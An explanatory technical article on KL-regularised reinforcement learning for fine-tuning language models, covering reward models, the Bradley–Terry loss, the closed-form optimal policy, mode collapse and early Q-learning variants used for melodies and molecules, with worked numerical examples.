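# KL-regularised reinforcement learning for fine-tuning language models, and how it led to direct preference optimisation

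## Language models, reward models and KL divergence

KL-regularised reinforcement learning is a way to fine-tune a language model, which means training it further after it has learned to predict text. The training raises a reward, a number that represents how good each response is, and penalises the model for moving away from its starting version. The size of the penalty depends on the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Researchers trained language models this way from 2016, and from 2019 the reward usually came from a second network trained on human comparisons of responses. Most people call this later form reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It took a lot of computation and was often unstable. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to pursue the same objective with an ordinary classification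 loss.

### Tokens, responses and policies

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, which Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained on human judgments in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Given the text so far, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. To produce a response, a program draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again, repeating until it draws a special end-of-text token or reaches a length limit.

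The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. If a response has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, its probability is 0.09. Longer responses have very small probabilities, so in practice programs add the logarithms of the token probabilities instead. In this example, the sum is −0.69 − 1.61 − 0.11, or about −2.41.

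In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in a given situation. A language model is already a policy, and its actions can be defined as either single tokens or full responses. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) treats each token as an action and gives a reward only when the summary is complete. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes its set-up in terms of full responses. The model responds to a prompt, the response earns one reward and the episode ends. A response has the same probability under both definitions. The token view is useful for algorithms that estimate which part of a response earned the reward, while the whole-response view makes the mathematics shorter.

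### Imitating demonstrations

Supervised fine-tuning is usually the first step after pretraining. People write good responses to a set of prompts, and training raises the log probability that the model assigns to those responses, token by token. Programs pad short examples to a common length with a filler token that the loss ignores, and many people reuse the end-of-text token as the filler. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) advise against this in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, because the loss then also ignores the real end of each response, and the model often fails to learn to stop.

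Stiennon and colleagues give three reasons why imitation has limits that more careful engineering does not remove. First, the loss does not distinguish important errors from unimportant ones, so it can penalise an invented fact and a harmless synonym equally. Second, the model must place probability on every demonstration, including the poor ones. Third, each token follows text written by a person during training, but in use it follows the model's own text, which may already contain errors. Rafailov and colleagues add the example of a coding assistant, which should recognise common programming mistakes but write code that resembles the best code in its training data, which may be rare.

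There are also tasks that nobody can demonstrate well. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of robots with many joints and bodies unlike ours. A person cannot easily steer such a robot through a backflip, but can watch two clips, each a second or two long, and pick the better attempt. About an hour of these comparisons was enough to train a simulated robot to do a backflip. Comparisons also worked better than numerical scores. In early experiments, Ziegler and colleagues found that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores, and that comparisons were almost as useful as scores on synthetic tasks.

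This evidence does not prove that labellers improve a model more by spending an hour on comparisons than by spending it on writing demonstrations. Stiennon and colleagues never trained a model on demonstrations that took as much labeller time as their comparisons, because they judged the experiment too expensive. The case for comparisons is strongest where good demonstrations are hard to obtain.

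### Measuring how far a policy has moved

Once training goes beyond imitation, the policy can drift anywhere that the reward leads it. To keep track of the drift, researchers freeze a copy of the starting model, the reference policy, and measure the KL divergence of the trained policy from it. For a prompt x, with π for the policy and π_ref for the reference policy:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = average, over responses y drawn from π, of ln [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

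Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B. The reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5, and the trained policy gives A 0.9 and B 0.1. The log ratio is ln(0.9/0.5) = 0.59 for A and ln(0.1/0.5) = −1.61 for B. The KL divergence is the average of these log ratios weighted by the trained policy's probabilities, which is 0.9 × 0.59 − 0.1 × 1.61, or about 0.37 nats. The nat is the unit when the logarithms are natural. The divergence is never negative, even though individual log ratios can be, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

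Swapping the two distributions gives a different answer, about 0.51 nats. The direction in the formula is practical because it averages over samples from the policy, which reinforcement learning produces anyway, and each sample needs only its log probability under the two models. The direction also determines which changes are penalised most. If the policy stops producing B altogether, the divergence is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, whereas the reverse divergence is infinite. But a policy that always gives a response to which the reference policy assigned one chance in a million has a divergence of ln(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats. The penalty is therefore small when the policy narrows to a few of the things the starting model would have written, and much larger when it favours text that the starting model would hardly ever have produced.

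The log probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so the log ratio is too. An average shift of 0.1 nats per token adds up to 5 nats over a 50-token response, so figures from tasks with different response lengths can differ even when the shift per token is the same.

### From comparisons to a score

Reinforcement learning requires a score for every sampled response, far more scores than people could supply by hand, so a reward model provides them. The reward model is a language model whose last layer, which produces next-token probabilities, is replaced with a new layer that has random starting weights and outputs a single number. It is built from a language model because scoring a response requires understanding its text.

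A reward model computes a score at every token, but only the last score is used as the reward. For one summary of a Reddit post, Huang and colleagues report a score of −4.87 at the first token, mostly negative scores after that, 0.24 at the closing question mark and 0.65 at the end-of-text token, so the summary's reward is 0.65. They found negative scores at almost all earlier tokens in every model they examined, so a program that reads the score one position too early will return a quite different reward.

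To train the network on comparisons, one needs a rule that links scores to choices. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets it out, each item has a positive strength p, and a judge prefers item i to item j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). Writing each strength as the exponential of a score r turns this into

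P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp r(x, y₁) / [ exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂) ] = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. Only the gap between the scores enters, and the gap equals the log odds of the preference. Christiano and colleagues compare it to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference in points predicts who wins.

Training then maximises the probability of the choices that people actually made. For a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l, the loss is

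loss = −ln σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

averaged over the dataset. This is logistic regression on differences in reward, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out.

| Gap between the two scores | Predicted preference for the higher-scored response | Loss if the labeller chose it | Loss if the labeller chose the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.47 | 0.97 |
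| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 |

If 73 labellers in 100 prefer the first of two responses, a reward gap of 1 between them gives the lowest average loss, about 0.58. A gap of 3 raises the loss to about 0.86, which is higher than the 0.69 from a gap of 0. The loss therefore penalises overconfidence, and given enough labels it pushes the gap towards the value that matches the true rate of preference.

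The rule is still an approximation, because it implies that people hardly ever err when the gap is large, yet people do sometimes click the wrong button. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming a 10% chance that the labeller answers at random, which keeps the predicted preference below 95% however large the gap. The losses in OpenAI's later language-model papers contain no such term.

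Labellers also disagree. In Ouyang et al., they agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, which limits how well any reward model can predict a single label. If labellers choose independently and every pair is equally hard, the highest possible accuracy is about 84%. If a little under half of the pairs are obvious and labellers choose at random on the rest, it is about 73%. The reward models reached 72.4% accuracy for labellers whose choices were in the training data and 69.6% for other labellers, so they may have had little room to improve.

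A reward model's high accuracy in predicting labellers' choices would not show that those choices measure the right thing. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) notes that a person may know whether a single summary is accurate or repetitive, but comparing two summaries requires weighing different faults against each other. Labellers in a hurry took a shortcut by favouring summaries that copied sentences from the source, and a reward model trained on such choices learns the same preference.

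### Choosing among more than two

Labellers spend much of their time reading the prompt, so it is more efficient to collect more than one comparison per reading. Ziegler and colleagues showed four responses and asked for the best. Their loss extends the pairwise one to four responses. It is −log(exp(r_b) / Σ_i exp(r_i)), where r_i is the score of response i and b is the chosen response. (The formula in the paper omits the minus sign.) If one response scores 1 and the other three score 0, the predicted chance of choosing the first is 48%, against 25% for a blind guess. The choices were hard. The researchers agreed with each other on about 60% of them, and with the hired labellers on only 38% for sentiment and 46% for summaries of Reddit posts.

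In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, which gives 6 pairs for four responses and 36 for nine. They dropped ties and used the pairwise loss on the rest. They first shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, but the reward model overfitted in a single pass because the pairs from one prompt overlap heavily. Each response appears in up to K − 1 of them and so is used in that many separate updates.

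The solution was to put all the pairs from a prompt into the same batch element and average their losses. Each response then needs only one pass through the network, so nine responses, which form 36 pairs, need nine passes. The reward model also stopped overfitting within a single pass over the training data. A batch of 64 prompts could hold up to 2,304 comparisons. The number of prompts is a better guide than the number of pairs to how much independent evidence such a dataset contains.

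### Why the scores need normalising

Take any reward model and add to its score a quantity f(x) that depends on the prompt alone. For two responses to the same prompt,

[ r(x, y_w) + f(x) ] − [ r(x, y_l) + f(x) ] = r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)

so every predicted preference, and the loss, stays exactly as it was. Scores of 2 and 1 fit the data as well as scores of 102 and 101. The same holds for the best-of-four loss, where the factor exp f(x) cancels from top and bottom. It follows that a score of 5 on one prompt and 3 on another says nothing about which response is better for its prompt. The sensible checks on a reward model are its accuracy on comparisons it has not seen, and whether its predicted rates match the observed ones.

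Rafailov and colleagues prove that such shifts also leave the best policy under the KL-regularised objective unchanged, a fact that direct preference optimisation uses. The shifts can still make that policy harder to learn. Simple reinforcement learning algorithms raise the probability of a sampled response in proportion to its reward. With rewards of 101 and 102, each update raises the probability of whichever response was sampled, and sampling noise hides the useful difference of 1 unless the offset is subtracted.

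Stiennon and colleagues shifted their reward model's scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0, and Ouyang and colleagues did the same with their labellers' demonstrations. Using one constant for the whole dataset corrects the overall average but doesn't remove differences between prompts. Subtracting the score of a human-written response to the same prompt also adjusts for those differences, and Rafailov and colleagues describe that baseline as a one-sample estimate of the right offset.

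Many implementations also rescale the reward. Ziegler and colleagues set its mean to 0 and its variance to 1 over samples from the starting model. According to *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (2025), most open-source code makes a similar adjustment before applying the KL penalty. Rescaling is meant to keep training stable. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) fixed the reward's standard deviation at 0.05, a value found by trial, because deep reinforcement learning was so sensitive to the reward's scale. In *Aligning Language Models for Icelandic Legal Text Summarization* (2025), training a 1.3-billion-parameter model was highly unstable until the researchers normalised the scores. Training then became much steadier, but the summaries did not improve.

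Rescaling the scores matters more than shifting them. In a Bradley–Terry model, doubling a score gap of 1 turns a 73% preference into an 88% one. Halving every score has the same effect on the best policy as doubling the strength of the KL penalty. Two runs with the same penalty setting but different score normalisation are therefore different experiments, which is easy to miss when copying settings from someone else's code.

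### The three stages

The full procedure, with the dataset sizes of Ouyang and colleagues, runs as follows.

1. Labellers write demonstrations, and supervised fine-tuning on about 13,000 prompts gives the starting policy.
2. Labellers rank several responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the rankings train the reward model.
3. The policy responds to about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scores the responses, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimisation (PPO), raises the score while a KL penalty holds the policy near its starting point.

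## What the KL-regularised objective asks for

To see why the third stage of training needs a KL penalty, consider which policy would be best without it.

### Maximising the reward alone

Without the KL penalty, training would maximise the expected reward, which is the average of r(x, y) over responses drawn from the policy. Any probability on a lower-scoring response brings this average down, so the best policy always gives the top-scoring response to each prompt. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) call this distribution collapse in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*.

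Without the KL penalty, the optimum would be a single response even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, and few people want a model that can write only one story. Better exploration would not help, because the problem is the optimum itself. Korbak and colleagues list work on translation, summarisation, story generation, dialogue and code in which training on a reward made text less fluent or less varied.

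They also consider the objection that, in translation or summarisation, a user may want only the best output. They reply that a full distribution shows how uncertain the model is, and that the most probable output is often poor. Methods that draw many samples and compare them, for example by taking the most common answer to a question, often do better than choosing the most probable output. This reply matters more to people who draw many samples than to someone who needs one good summary.

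Expected reward doesn't distinguish between responses that share the top score. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, studies rewards of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Under these rewards, a policy that always gives the same correct answer scores the same as one that gives all the correct answers in their original relative proportions.

### Adding the penalty

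The KL-regularised objective subtracts a multiple of the KL divergence from the expected reward:

J(π) = average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL coefficient β is the extra reward needed to offset one more nat of divergence. Since the KL divergence is an average over samples from the policy, J equals the average of a modified reward, r(x, y) − β ln[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)].

Ziegler and colleagues give three reasons for the KL penalty. It encourages variety, because the penalty on a response grows as the policy makes that response more likely. It keeps the policy's responses within the range where the reward model's scores are still valid. In their style tasks, it was also part of the task definition, because labellers judged only the style and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic.

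The best policy under this objective has an exact formula. For a single prompt, omitting x and writing Σ for a sum over all possible responses,

J(π) = Σ π(y) [ r(y) − β ln( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ]

Taking −β outside the sum gives

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) [ ln( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) − r(y)/β ]

Since r(y)/β is the logarithm of exp(r(y)/β), it can go inside the other logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) ln( π(y) / [ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) ] )

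The expression in square brackets would be a probability distribution over responses if it summed to 1. Call its sum Z and divide by it:

Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Replacing the square brackets with Z π\*(y) leaves

J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π\*)

The partition function Z does not depend on the policy, so training can affect only the second term, which is zero when the policy equals π\* and negative otherwise. The target distribution π\* is therefore the unique best policy, and the objective's value there is β ln Z. This holds as long as β is positive and rewards have an upper limit, which keeps Z finite.

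The KL penalty measures how far the policy is from the reference policy, while the KL divergence in the last line measures how far it is from the target, π\*. Dymetman points out that the last line still applies when the network cannot represent π\*. Among the policies the network can represent, the one with the highest J has the smallest KL divergence to π\*.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same formula by setting the derivative of J with respect to each response's probability to zero, under the constraint that the probabilities sum to 1. This shows that the modified reward equals β ln Z for every response at the optimum. A response therefore becomes more likely than under the reference policy if its reward is above β ln Z, and less likely if its reward is below.

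Computing Z exactly is infeasible for a language model, because Z is a sum over every possible response. Even for the 24-token continuations in Ziegler and colleagues' experiments on style, GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 10¹¹³ possibilities. Training does not need Z, because β ln Z does not depend on the policy. Direct preference optimisation uses the fact that Z also cancels from the ratio of the probabilities of two responses to the same prompt.

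### An example with three responses

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2. At β = 1, the weights π_ref exp(r/β) are 0.6, 0.3 × 2.718 = 0.815 and 0.1 × 7.389 = 0.739. They sum to Z = 2.154, and dividing by Z gives the optimal policy's probabilities, which are 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34.

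| β | A | B | C | Expected reward | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.55 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 1.06 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 1.59 | 1.06 |
| 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.30 |

At β = 1, the target has a value of 1.06 − 0.30, or about 0.77, and the reference policy has a value of 0.50. A policy that always gives C has the highest possible reward, 2, but its KL divergence is ln 10 = 2.30, so its value is −0.30, which is worse than leaving the reference policy unchanged.

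Response B, with a reward of 1, is more likely than under the reference model at β = 1 but less likely at β = 0.5. A response gains probability only if its reward exceeds β ln Z, and this threshold rises as β falls. It is 0.77 at β = 1 and 1.06 at β = 0.5.

The target is almost the same as the reference policy when β is very large, and it puts nearly all of its probability on the highest-reward responses when β is very small. If B and C both had a reward of 2, expected reward alone would not determine how to divide the probability between them. The penalty would preserve their original ratio of three to one however small β is, so as β approaches zero, their probabilities would approach 0.75 for B and 0.25 for C. Dymetman proves this for rewards of 1 for correct answers and 0 for incorrect ones, where the target approaches the reference policy with its incorrect answers filtered out as β approaches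 zero.

Dymetman also shows that the same β can have very different effects. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, a target that is correct 90% of the time requires a β of about 0.23 when the starting model is correct 10% of the time, and about 0.46 when it is correct half the time.

### Where the formula came from

The formula is older than its use in language models. *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* (Todorov, 2006) considers a system that moves at random between states and a controller that can change the probability of each move. The controller incurs a cost equal to the KL divergence between the controlled and uncontrolled probabilities. The best controller multiplies each uncontrolled probability by exp(−v), where v is the cost still to come from the next state, and then normalises. Replacing negative cost with reward gives the target distribution at β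 = 1.

Dymetman credits Todorov and Bert Kappen, who published a related result for continuous systems in 2005. *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem* (2009), which Kappen co-wrote, treats such control problems as statistical inference.

Reward-weighted regression is a closely related method, which *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (2021) traces to Dayan and Hinton in 1997 and Peters and Schaal in 2007. It samples actions from the current policy, then fits a new policy to them by maximum likelihood, weighting actions with higher returns more heavily. If the weights are exp(r/β) and the samples come from the reference policy, one perfect round of fitting produces the target distribution. A second round would multiply by exp(r/β) again, which has the same effect as halving β. Repeated rounds therefore move the policy towards collapse unless something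 keeps it close to its starting point.

### How close PPO came to the optimum

Because the optimum has a formula, we can check how close a training algorithm gets to it. Ziegler and colleagues did this with a 124-million-parameter model that continued excerpts from books. They used a known reward function, a sentiment classifier's log odds that a text was a positive review. They drew many continuations from the starting model and weighted each by exp(r/β). The weighted average reward estimates the expected reward under the target distribution, and varying β gives the highest achievable reward at each KL divergence.

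PPO fell well short of this curve after 2 million continuations, the amount of training used in the main experiments. Longer training closed most of the gap, so the shortfall came mainly from incomplete optimisation. A run that stops early can therefore reach a lower reward than is possible at its KL divergence.

The check works only near the starting model. A typical response from a target 10 nats away is about e¹⁰, or 22,000, times as likely under the target as under the starting model, so a sampler would need to draw tens of thousands of continuations per prompt to find any such responses. PPO reached higher rewards at larger KL divergences, where Ziegler and colleagues could not feasibly run the comparison. Their result also comes from one small model with short outputs and doesn't cover errors in a learned reward.

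### The objective as Bayesian inference

Korbak and colleagues argue that the formula for the target is Bayes' rule. The reference policy is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and the target is the posterior. In their proof, β is 1 and every reward is zero or negative, so exp(r) lies between 0 and 1 and can serve as a probability. For example, if r is the log probability that a text is inoffensive, the target is the reference policy conditioned on the text being inoffensive.

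The three-response example can be read the same way. Subtracting 2 from every reward gives −2, −1 and 0, which leaves the target unchanged. The values of exp(r) are then 0.14, 0.37 and 1. Suppose a program samples from the reference policy and keeps A 14% of the time, B 37% of the time and C always. It keeps about 29% of the samples. Of those, 28% are A, 38% are B and 34% are C, which are the target's probabilities at β = 1.

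Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty is then a form of variational inference, which approximates a posterior by finding the closest distribution in a family that is easier to work with. This view makes it easier to distinguish two kinds of failure. The target may be wrong because the reward is wrong, or training may fail to reach a good target, as PPO did in Ziegler and colleagues' shorter runs.

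The target distribution can also be used without training the model. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) does this for models that are available only through a paid interface. The method runs several attempts at a task in parallel, predicts the reward still to come for each, and periodically drops weak attempts and copies strong ones. With enough attempts and exact predictions, the weighted attempts would follow the target distribution. On three sets of tasks, including online shopping and simulated science experiments, the method beat prompting. With enough computation, it also beat training by group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a variant of PPO. In practice the predictions are approximate, and someone who needs one answer can keep the best attempt, so the results are better evidence that the method is useful than that it samples the target accurately.

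Korbak and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. They say that maximising reward without a KL penalty produces degenerate text, while some methods that minimise a divergence without reinforcement learning work well. They conclude that KL-regularised reinforcement learning works because it moves the model towards a target distribution, not because it maximises reward.

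The first premise is true of the exact optimum, but real training stops before reaching it. Dymetman cites two papers from 2025 that recommend dropping the KL penalty for long mathematical reasoning, on the grounds that it is too conservative. But training on checkable answers often has the drawback that Korbak and colleagues would expect. Models answer correctly more often on the first attempt, yet when given many attempts they sometimes solve fewer problems than the starting model.

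To support the second premise, Korbak and colleagues rely mainly on a method that minimises the forward KL divergence, which averages over the target distribution, and gets results comparable to those of KL-regularised reinforcement learning. This shows that reinforcement learning is unnecessary, but not that it is a mistake to describe KL-regularised fine-tuning as reinforcement learning. The equation J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π\*) is exact, so any run that maximises one side also maximises the other. Todorov presented KL control as a way to simplify reinforcement learning. If KL control counts as reinforcement learning, the penalty was part of the field long before language models used it. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, reports that a reinforcement learning method for reducing noise in gradient estimates also improves distribution matching.

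The Bayesian reading is least convincing as an account of β. If the scores keep their Bradley–Terry scale, then at β = 1 the target's odds between two responses are the reference policy's odds multiplied by the odds that a labeller prefers the first. At β = 0.1, the labeller's odds are raised to the tenth power, as if the same evidence counted ten times. A reward gap of 1, which corresponds to a 73% preference, then multiplies the odds by about 22,000 instead of 2.7. Nothing in Bayes' rule justifies this. Korbak and colleagues concede that their view helps little in choosing such settings, and that a reward model is only a proxy that a policy can exploit.

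They also concede that they cannot explain why expected reward rose roughly linearly with the square root of the KL divergence during training, as Bai and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2022. The target formula explains part of this pattern. If rewards under the reference policy are normally distributed with standard deviation s, the target's expected reward is s√(2 KL) higher than the reference policy's. But this result compares the optima for different values of β, and a training run does not necessarily pass through those optima.

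### Whether the target itself is narrow

Korbak and colleagues credit the penalty with preserving the original model's variety. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) makes the stronger claim that the penalty prevents mode collapse, meaning concentration on one or a few responses. Its proof is that the target gives some probability to every response the reference policy could produce. That is correct, but the probability can be tiny, as in the three-response example at β = 0.1, where response A has a probability of about one in 80 million.

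GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the target is often narrow by construction. They compare two responses under the target, where Z cancels:

ln[ π\*(y₁)/π\*(y₂) ] = ln[ π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂) ] + [ r(y₁) − r(y₂) ]/β

At β = 0.001, which has been described as a common setting, a reward gap of 0.1 between two responses adds 100 to the log of their probability ratio. If the two were equally likely before training, the higher-reward one becomes about 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. With graded rewards and a small β, a perfectly trained policy would therefore give nearly the same response every time.

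The equation also gives the value of β at which a rare, better response overtakes a common, worse one. In the three-response example, C overtakes B when β falls below 1/ln 3, about 0.91. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this kind of prediction on a small problem with two good regions. The formula predicted a switch at β = 0.132, and the trained policy's preference changed between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

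When two answers have equal rewards, the second term of the equation is zero, so the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the reference policy, whatever the value of β. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a failure too, because a rare correct answer never becomes more likely relative to a common one. Whether this is collapse depends on the standard, since the target keeps all of the reference policy's variety among correct answers but adds none.

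In one experiment, Qwen2.5-3B, an open model with about 3 billion parameters, was asked to pick 1 or 2 at random and received a reward of 1 for either answer. All but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving a single answer, usually 1, which the starting model already favoured. The target formula cannot fully explain this, since equal rewards should have preserved the original ratio, and it cannot explain at all why some runs settled on the less likely answer, so something in the training must also have reduced variety.

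Many researchers attribute mode collapse to the direction of the KL divergence. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026), for example, says that methods which minimise the reverse KL divergence, which averages over the policy, tend to settle on a single solution. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that this holds when the policy is too simple to match the target, and that a flexible policy can match a varied target by minimising the KL divergence in either direction. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead attributes the collapse to the expected reward itself. On that account, the KL penalty only opposes the collapse and needs careful tuning to prevent it.

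Dymetman's toy model shows how an inflexible policy and a small β can together concentrate probability on a few correct outputs. The model generates sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three, and a sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match. Nine of the 27 possible sequences are correct. Each token's probability depends only on the previous token, so the policy cannot use the first token when it generates the last. At β = 0.2, the best policy that training found put 97% of its probability on the three sequences made of a single repeated token. The filtered starting model would have given about 49% to the other six correct sequences. At β = 0.1, the best policy put 97% on just one sequence of a single repeated token. Training at small β still collapsed when Dymetman used a policy that could represent the target exactly, so limited memory was not the only cause.

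GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the reward to broaden the target. They adjust the reward for every response above a quality threshold to cancel the reference policy's preferences, which gives all such responses equal probability under the target. In the number experiment, many runs then produced 1 and 2 about equally often. On open-ended questions, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 1.45 to 1.60 on a reward model not used in its training, compared with 1.28 to 1.32 for models trained with two standard algorithms, with standard errors of about 0.1. Its answers varied more in wording but not in meaning.

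The change also weakens the penalty's protection against reward model errors. If two responses are above the threshold, an odd one that the reward model overrates has the same target probability as a natural one. The method is therefore safer with a reliable check, such as a test of whether an answer is correct, than with a reward model trained on human comparisons.

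## Early training by Q-learning with a KL penalty

Even with a formula for the target distribution, a network must still be trained to sample from it. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2017) were the first to train neural sequence models on the KL-regularised objective, in *Sequence Tutor*, which they began work on in 2016. They used Q-learning, a method older than PPO, to train models that generated melodies and molecules.

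### Learning the value of each token

Q-learning estimates action values. The value Q(s, a) is the total reward to expect after taking action a in situation s and making the best choices from then on. For a sequence model, s is the tokens so far and a is the next token. The values satisfy

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

where s′ is the sequence with a appended, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. Training moves the network's estimate of the left side towards the right side. A second copy of the network, which changes more slowly, computes the right side so that the goal does not shift with every update. The finished policy picks the token with the highest value. In principle the training sequences can come from any source, because the equation holds whoever chose the tokens.

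Jaques and colleagues first trained a small recurrent network to predict the next note or character. They then made three copies of it, two for Q-learning and one frozen as the reference policy, which they called the prior. Their objective was the expected reward divided by a constant c, minus the KL divergence from the prior. Multiplying this by c gives the objective J, so c is the KL coefficient β.

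### Three ways to include the prior

In the simplest variant, the reward for each token is r/c + ln p, where p is the token's probability under the frozen prior network. The full KL penalty, which is the average of ln π − ln p, would also add −ln π to the reward, encouraging the policy to spread its probability. Without that term, each sequence has a fixed score, and the best policy always produces the highest-scoring sequence.

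In the earlier example with three responses, at β = 1, the scores are −0.51 for A, −0.20 for B and −0.30 for C. The best policy under this variant always gives B, whereas the target distribution gives B only 38% of the time. Jaques and colleagues therefore sampled each token with probability proportional to exp Q instead of using the deterministic policy.

Ψ-learning keeps the missing term, which turns the maximum into the logarithm of a sum:

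Ψ(s, a) = r(s, a)/c + ln p(a | s) + γ ln Σ exp Ψ(s′, a′)

π(a | s) = exp Ψ(s, a) / Σ exp Ψ(s, a′)

Unlike the maximum, the sum includes every continuation, not just the best one. Suppose tokens X and Y are equally good in themselves, but X has one continuation with a value of 0 and Y has two such continuations. The maximum is 0 for both tokens. The log of the sum is 0 for X and ln 2, or 0.69, for Y, so the policy chooses Y twice as often as X. All three sequences are then equally likely, as the target distribution requires, because their total scores are equal. Sampling from the first variant's values would choose X half the time.

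G-learning writes Ψ as ln p + G and trains the network to predict only G:

G(s, a) = r(s, a)/c + γ ln Σ p(a′ | s′) exp G(s′, a′)

The policy is then proportional to p exp G. The best policy is the same as in Ψ-learning, but the network no longer has to reproduce the prior, because the frozen copy supplies it at every step.

With no discounting (γ = 1), both methods have the target distribution as their optimum. The music experiments used γ = 0.5, so a reward ten notes ahead counted about a thousandth as much as an immediate one. The networks were therefore learning a more short-sighted policy than the formula describes.

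The names Ψ-learning and G-learning come from earlier algorithms that used the penalty as an aid to learning. Rawlik, Toussaint and Vijayakumar (2010) introduced Ψ-learning in *Approximate Inference and Stochastic Optimal Control*. Its prior is the policy from the previous iteration, and they conjectured that the policy would converge to the optimum of the original problem, without a penalty. Fox, Pakman and Tishby (2015) introduced G-learning in *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates*. They used a simple fixed prior, usually uniform, and weakened the penalty as data accumulated until the method became ordinary Q-learning. Jaques and colleagues made the penalty permanent because their prior contained knowledge that they wanted to keep.

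### Melodies and molecules

For the music experiment, Jaques and colleagues trained the starting network on melodies from 30,000 songs. The network chose among 38 actions at each step. Its melodies tended to wander or repeat one note. The reward came from rules in a composition textbook, such as staying in key and repeating short motifs, with a penalty of 100 points for repeating a note excessively. The researchers then generated 100,000 melodies from each model and counted how often the melodies followed the rules.

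| Measure | Starting model | Q-learning with log prior | Ψ-learning | G-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes in excessive repeats | 63.3% | 0.0% | 0.02% | 0.03% |
| Notes outside the key | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.6% | 28.7% |
| Melodies starting on the tonic | 0.9% | 28.8% | 28.7% | 0.0% |
| Notes in a motif | 5.9% | 75.7% | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Melodic leaps that are resolved | 77.2% | 91.1% | 90.0% | 52.2% |
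| Melodies with a unique highest note | 64.7% | 56.4% | 59.4% | 37.1% |

The last metric got worse in all three models. Jaques and colleagues blame the small reward, 3 points at the end of the melody. The heavy discount probably contributed, since hardly any of that reward would have reached the earlier notes.

They also trained a model on the rules alone, with no prior. The frozen network gave this model's notes an average log probability of −3.65, about what each note would get if all 38 options were equally likely. The three models with a prior stayed above this level through 3 million training steps. G-learning stayed closest to the prior and had a slightly lower reward.

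In 192 paired comparisons, online workers preferred the melodies of all three trained models to those of the starting model. They liked G-learning least of the three and showed no clear preference between the other two. That similarity is less surprising because both models were sampled from a distribution over values, even though only one had a deterministic optimum. The study is good evidence that training on the rules made the melodies more pleasant. It does not show whether the prior helped, because the listeners did not hear the model trained without one. The evidence for the prior is the log probability, which the penalty raises directly.

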